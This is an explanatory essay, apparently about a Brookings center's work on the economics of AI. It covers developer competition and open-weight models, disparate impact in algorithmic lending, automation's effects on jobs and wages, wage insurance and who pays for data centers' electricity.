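Business customers are also divided among suppliers. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey of companies that build AI agents. Of the 162 that named a main platform, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together had received 69 percent of all spending on generative AI. That figure measures spending rather than choice of platform, so the difference isn't evidence of lost market share, but the survey suggests that no single supplier dominates.

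Much of the pressure on the leaders comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2023 they were far behind. Meta's Llama 2 got 39.9 on a combined score by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one was 177 days behind.

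Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average for 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the gap for hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months.

Free models matter for competition because they remove F for everyone except the developer that trained them. A cloud company can download one and sell its use for little more than the running cost, which limits what the leaders can charge for any task the free model does well. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, reported in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open model was three index points behind the closed leader at 60 percent of the price. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok thought people overrated the threat from open models, because closed models are also getting cheaper at any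 given level of performance.

The pressure lasts only while someone pays to train models and gives them away. Meta could afford to do this with Llama because it earns its money from advertising. A developer without such income might stop giving its models away once they are good enough to sell.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent in less than 18 months.

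OpenAI made both models in that example, so competition may explain only part of the drop. Better methods and chips reduce costs in any market, and even a monopolist would pass on some of the savings. The figures also exclude the cost of reaching the frontier. Parekh put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Those sums cover more than training, but xAI's quick rise would probably be much harder to repeat now.

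The 2023 forecast that a few developers would lead, with many others behind them, has held up well. Its emphasis on natural monopoly has held up less well so far, since the market has grown enough to support several developers with very high costs. The later warning about tipping is harder to judge because, if AI is helping one laboratory pull away, the lead would appear first in models that outsiders can't test. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

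In September 2022, the center also hosted Tim Wu, then President Biden's adviser on technology and competition, for a talk on antitrust in industries such as farming, baby formula and health care. Three former antitrust officials, Bill Baer, Edith Ramirez and Howard Shelanski, responded to his remarks (Brookings). The event deliberately excluded digital markets, so it does not show Wu's views on AI developers.

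### Lending by people and by algorithms

Vipra and Korinek also wanted AI to follow the same rules as the people and products it competes with. A lender should face the same ban on discrimination whether a loan officer or a model makes the decision, and financial advice should meet similar standards whether it comes from a person or a model. Otherwise a company could escape a rule by automating the work.

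A lending model can disadvantage a group without using race or sex, an effect called disparate impact. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the model approves 600 from group A and 420 from group B. Group B's approval rate is 42 percent, which is 0.70 times group A's rate of 60 percent. The cause might be a neutral-looking factor, such as length of credit history, that differs between the groups.

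Hiring regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 between two groups' selection rates as a rough warning sign, and some lenders apply the same test to approval rates. A low ratio is not illegal by itself. Under the usual legal standard, the lender can defend its model by showing it serves a legitimate business need. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory model would serve that need equally well. If another model approved 58 percent of group A and 49 percent of group B with no more defaults, the ratio would be 0.84, and the lender would have trouble defending its original model.

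The same numbers can have a different cause. Suppose the model approves 60 percent of everyone it can score, but 300 applicants from group B have too little financial history to get a score. The model approves 420 of the other 700. The ratio is 1.0 among applicants with scores, but still 0.70 among all applicants. Adjusting the model's formula would not help the 300 without scores, who need a lender that will consider other evidence, such as rent payments.

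Catherine Tucker of MIT calls this kind of problem "algorithmic exclusion". The Hamilton Project released her proposal on the subject alongside a webinar it hosted on December 4, 2025. Patnaik moderated the panel, where Tucker, Turner Lee and Tara Sinclair of George Washington University discussed whether algorithms need new rules or whether governments can adapt existing ones, including those against discrimination.

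Market concentration can make either problem worse. An applicant rejected by one biased loan officer can try another bank, but if most banks rent the same model, the second bank will probably reject the applicant too. Vipra and Korinek warned that, across the economy, every product built on a model can inherit its biases. They also suggested requiring the most important developers to invest in safety research, much as regulators require large banks to hold capital.

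The center itself has done little on AI in finance. None of its ten AI and energy events from 2022 to 2026 was mainly about lending, banking or financial supervision. The closest was a session on cybersecurity and systemic risk at the 2024 conference. In December 2021, Michael Akinwumi and four co-authors published a more specific paper, a fair-lending agenda for federal regulators. It called for lenders to search for less discriminatory models and for bank examiners to treat discrimination as a risk of using a model, as they do inaccuracy.

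Federal policy has since moved the other way. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so older descriptions of those rules may be out of date. That act covers all kinds of credit, but mortgage borrowers are also protected by the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and an agency can't overturn that decision.

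States can also act on their own. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, whose model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state said this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

Vipra and Korinek's principle of treating people and AI equally does not determine how strict the rules should be. A government could satisfy it by dropping disparate impact rules for both loan officers and algorithms. The 420 approvals in group B would then be equally hard to challenge whether a loan officer or an algorithm made the decisions.

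## Who gains and who pays: jobs, incomes and electricity bills

A rule that applies equally to loan officers and algorithms doesn't help a loan officer whose job is automated. Most of the economists the center has invited to discuss AI and work think governments can help such people and also influence whether companies build AI to replace workers or to make them more productive, through taxes, research funding and regulation.

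### Steering AI toward workers

Korinek discussed this idea on December 13, 2021 with Daron Acemoglu, who had recently written the paper *Harms of AI*. Acemoglu argued that without proper regulation AI could damage competition and privacy, fuel inequality and harm democratic debate, while failing to make workers more productive, according to Brookings' *The promises and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021).

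Companies automate to save money, but the saving can be tiny compared with what the worker loses. Suppose a company pays $20 an hour for a task that a machine can do for $19. Switching saves the company $1 an hour, and a worker loses a $20-an-hour job. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call technologies that replace workers for such small savings "so-so".

Three months later, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz discussed something worse, innovations that "extract rents and destroy value", as Brookings put it. A rent here is income from a privileged position rather than from producing anything. For example, a retailer might spend $5 million on software that predicts the most each customer will pay, then charge customers $20 million more for the same goods. The retailer gains $15 million and its customers lose $20 million, so society is $5 million worse off.

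Stiglitz and Korinek's research also gives a reason to steer innovations that do create wealth. If governments could compensate people who lose out at no cost, they could let companies choose the most productive technology. In practice, taxes have costs and compensation often isn't paid, so workers may do better under a technology that produces slightly less but employs more of them.

### The Turing Trap

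In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person. Erik Brynjolfsson came to think this was the wrong goal for researchers, as he told Korinek in Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022). A machine that closely imitates workers makes them unnecessary, which lowers wages and sends most of the new wealth to the machine's owner, while one that extends what people can do, like a bulldozer, makes their labor more valuable. Imitation also limits what a technology can achieve, since automating a potter's work makes pots cheaper but produces nothing new.

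Brynjolfsson worried most that people would lose bargaining power. Workers can strike or leave, so a company that needs them has to share some of what it earns. People whom no company needs might still receive a basic income, but they would be "kind of at the mercy of that kind of benevolence". If a later government cut the payments, they would have nothing to withhold in return.

He thought researchers, executives and lawmakers all had the wrong incentives. Most AI benchmarks measure how well a machine does what people already do, and researchers are very good at reaching the targets they are given. He wanted benchmarks that measure how well people perform with a machine's help. Executives find it easier to cut the cost of an existing task than to invent a product. Lawmakers tax labor more heavily than capital, although the rates were equal in 1986.

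Taxing labor more than machines can lead a company to automate even when the machine costs more before tax. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour before tax and a machine costs $22. With a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on machines, the company pays $25 for the worker or $23.10 for the machine. It saves $1.90 an hour by choosing the machine, although the work now uses $2 more in resources.

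Brynjolfsson suggested taxing labor and capital equally, perhaps through a value-added tax, or going further by favoring technology that augments workers. Like a carbon tax, this would leave each decision to managers. Equal treatment seems more practical, although defenders of low capital taxes argue that they encourage investment and so may raise wages. To reward augmentation, officials would have to decide which software augments people, a distinction Brynjolfsson admitted is hard to make. The effect on workers also depends on how customers respond. When jet engines made flying faster and cheaper, people spent more on air travel.

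Korinek wondered whether society could avoid the trap. If a job has ten steps and AI takes over nine, the worker can spend all day on the tenth and become more productive. Once AI can do the tenth step too, the employer no longer needs the worker. Augmentation might therefore be an early stage of automation. Brynjolfsson accepted that this could happen eventually, but he expected people to remain indispensable for a few decades.

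Korinek also objected that work is often a burden, and that paid labor has been the main source of income for only about 250 years. He asked, "should we free labor rather than augment labor?" Brynjolfsson replied that many people find meaning in work, and that places where benefit checks replaced paychecks have some of the highest rates of suicide and drug deaths. That is weak evidence against freeing people from work, because those places also lost money, businesses and younger residents. By the end, the two men largely agreed, wanting decent jobs for now and other ways of sharing income later.

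In "Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work", a paper from the same year, Korinek and Megan Juelfs had taken the radical case further. They imagined machines so capable that human labor loses most of its market value, and asked how a planner maximizing total well-being would divide work and income. As machines produced more, the planner would let people stop working, starting with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. Many welfare systems do nearly the opposite by requiring people with low earning power to work.

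In Korinek and Juelfs's scenario, people would live on widely shared capital or public benefits. They could still work for enjoyment, and a planner would encourage work if it supported social ties or political stability. This answers Brynjolfsson's point about meaning better than his point about power, because Korinek and Juelfs assume that the planner cares about everyone, and Brynjolfsson worried that the people in charge might not.

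In April 2024 the center held an event called "Work in the age of artificial intelligence", which Korinek moderated. The near-term agenda covered ways to steer AI's effects on jobs, help workers adapt and spread the benefits, according to the Benton Institute. The longer-term question was how to keep prosperity widely shared if AI reached human-level capabilities. The panelists included Daniel Susskind, who wrote *A World Without Work*, and Acemoglu, who was skeptical of AI's near-term effects and estimated that spring that it would raise total productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years.

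Acemoglu and his co-authors made more specific proposals in *Building pro-worker AI*, a February 2026 essay for the Hamilton Project at Brookings. These include formal ways for workers to be heard, legal protection against "expertise theft", and looser occupational licensing, which would let people with AI tools do some work that the law now reserves for licensed professionals.

### What has happened to jobs so far

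In a conversation with Patnaik on June 10, 2026, Neil Thompson said he expected AI to arrive more like a "rising tide" than a tidal wave, according to Spotlight on Poverty's *Will AI Lift Up Low-Income Americans—Or Leave Them Behind?*. He expected jobs to change gradually, which would give governments time to plan, and the effects to vary by occupation rather than divide office workers from manual workers.

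Danish data support the idea of a slow start. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who wrote about their research for the center in October, surveyed workers in late 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports that the surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, so they didn't have to rely on what people remembered earning.

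Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period. If pay rose 5.0 percent among people who adopted chatbots and 4.8 percent among similar people who didn't, the estimated effect would be 0.2 percentage points. The comparison removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as inflation, but it also removes any effect of AI that the two groups share.

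Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that two years after ChatGPT's launch, AI had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, for workers or for workplaces. They could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. They found that the work itself had changed more, with employers adding tasks such as checking AI output. Some adopters had also moved into higher-paying occupations, but too few to raise average earnings.

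American payroll data look worse for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers through June 2026. They found no economy-wide job loss, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

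Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), so the 19 percent figure does not mean that 19 percent of them lost their jobs. If both figures describe roughly the same group, for every 100 of these workers employed in November 2022, 89 were employed in June 2026, when there would otherwise have been about 110 (89 divided by 0.81). Much of the gap between 89 and 110 is therefore employment growth that did not happen.

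The Danish and American results can both be right. An earlier version of the American study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), found that companies had mostly adjusted employment rather than pay. A company that hires fewer beginners can leave everyone else's pay and hours unchanged. The American data also run about a year and a half longer than the Danish results.

The 2025 version gives Brynjolfsson's older argument some support, because the employment changes were concentrated where AI automates work rather than augments it. It also makes one of his 2022 examples look less reassuring. He had praised Cresta, whose software advises call center staff while they talk to customers, because the least experienced staff benefited most. But if software quickly brings beginners up to standard, an employer may need fewer of them.

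AI may not be the main cause of the gap among young workers. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and some companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The 2025 result held up when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out technology firms, which makes a slump in that industry a less likely explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* still described the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. New graduates have had a hard time, with unemployment at 5.6 percent in early 2026 according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, but that figure alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of a generally weak market for beginners.

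None of this resembles the collapse in the value of labor that Korinek and Juelfs imagined, but it is only weak evidence against their scenario. By Korinek's ten-step argument, wages could hold up or even rise until AI can do the last step, so the data might look much the same shortly before a collapse as they would if none were coming. For the same reason, a stable labor market isn't evidence for the scenario either. The Danish surveys also covered the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do far less on their own than later systems.

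Anthropic, which sells such systems, warned in a June 2026 policy framework that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor". It cited research by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that includes a scenario in which output doubles while wages collapse. The warning is a forecast, but it concerns the systems about which the employment data are least informative.

### Plans for workers

Thompson saw some reasons for optimism about people on low incomes. AI could give them cheap versions of services that once required an expensive consultant, such as help finding the right school for a child with unusual needs. Official statistics might miss much of this gain. GDP gives little or no weight to free services, as Brynjolfsson had told Korinek, even though the median Facebook user wanted $30 to $40 a month to give up the site.

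AI could also open skilled occupations to more people. Thompson compared it to GPS, which let people become drivers without memorizing a city's streets but made that knowledge less valuable for drivers who had spent years learning it. If AI lets nurses take on more advanced work, they may gain at the expense of people who already do it. He was also concerned about towns that depend on one kind of work, such as customer service, because a laid-off worker there can't easily find another employer.

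He was more concerned about ownership. Each person has only "one person's worth of labor", which limits how unequal earnings from work can become, but there is no such limit on how much capital one person can own. He was open to broad ownership or a sovereign wealth fund, a public investment fund that could share its returns with citizens. He thought these might last longer than government checks. They would also partly address Brynjolfsson's worry about benevolence, because people would have a claim on profits even if nobody needed their labor. A government could still take money from a public fund, however.

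In September, Thompson and Guy Ben-Ishai wrote in the center's *Workforce policy for the age of AI* that AI's effects would be uneven. They called for targeted policies that adapt as conditions change, instead of "sweeping intervention". That fits the evidence so far, but targeting works only if officials can identify the people AI has harmed. Graduates whom companies would have hired if not for AI are much harder to identify than laid-off workers, because a layoff leaves a record.

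The same problem affects insurance for displaced workers. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, offered the center's readers new details and costs for protecting workers from disruption by AI. A decade earlier he had made the case for a related idea, wage insurance, which pays people who lose a job and find another at lower pay. In the example from Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), eligible workers would receive half of their lost earnings, up to $200 a week. These are the terms of the 2016 example, not of the new plan, but they show whom this kind of insurance helps:

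| Old weekly pay | New weekly pay | Insurance payment | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| $1,500 | $900 | $200 | $1,100 |
| $800 | No new job | $0 | $0, plus any unemployment benefits |
| No earlier job | $400 | $0 | $400 |

The worker in the first row gets back half the loss. The second loses $600 a week, but the cap reduces the payment from $300 to $200, a third of the loss. The third receives nothing until they find a job, which gives them a reason to accept a lower-paid one. The fourth might be a graduate who wanted an $800 job that a company never advertised. Wage insurance pays this person nothing, although the best evidence of harm so far concerns young people.

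On these terms, a million workers receiving the maximum for a year would cost $10.4 billion. Funding this with a payroll tax would make labor more expensive and widen the gap that Brynjolfsson criticized. General taxes would avoid that, but wage insurance would then have to compete with other spending every year.

A U.S. federal program paid wage insurance to workers aged 50 or older who had lost jobs because of imports. It covered half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 over two years, until its authorization lapsed in 2022. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. A version limited to AI would need to show that AI had caused a layoff, which may be harder than tracing one to imports. Covering every displaced worker would avoid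 this difficulty but cost more.

### Who pays for AI's electricity

AI can also raise people's electricity bills, whether or not they use it. On November 19, 2026, the center held a session titled "AI and energy costs: Market and policy solutions". The basic dispute is over who should pay for the power plants and lines that data centers need.

New demand for electricity can lower or raise other customers' bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data center then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility has spare capacity, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If it has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new equipment and spreads that cost over all its customers, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save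 about $167 in the first case and pay about $167 more in the second.

Two speakers at the center's March event on electricity prices have studied how growing demand affects prices. Ryan Wiser and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, which is consistent with the case where the grid has spare capacity. Joseph Bowring's firm, Monitoring Analytics, monitors the wholesale market of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It attributed $9.3 billion of PJM's capacity costs for 2025–26 to data centers. These costs are payments to power plants for being available when the grid needs them. Because an auction sets the price, new demand can raise what everyone pays even for existing plants, so a data center can raise its neighbors' bills even if it pays for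 its own power lines.

Another danger is that the data center closes early. The remaining customers in the example would then have to cover $1.4 billion while using 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which comes to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ohio's regulators tried to prevent this in 2025 by requiring large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years.

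*'Buckle up'* (Kirkland and Marshall, 2026) reports that speakers at an energy conference in June 2026 called for more government action to keep data center costs off other customers' bills. In July, President Trump announced that more than 200 governors, utilities, data center developers and others had signed his Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The pledge is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, according to *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* (Worland, 2026). A utility that signed it can still ask state regulators to let it spread new costs across all its customers, and the regulators' decision will affect household bills more than the pledge will.
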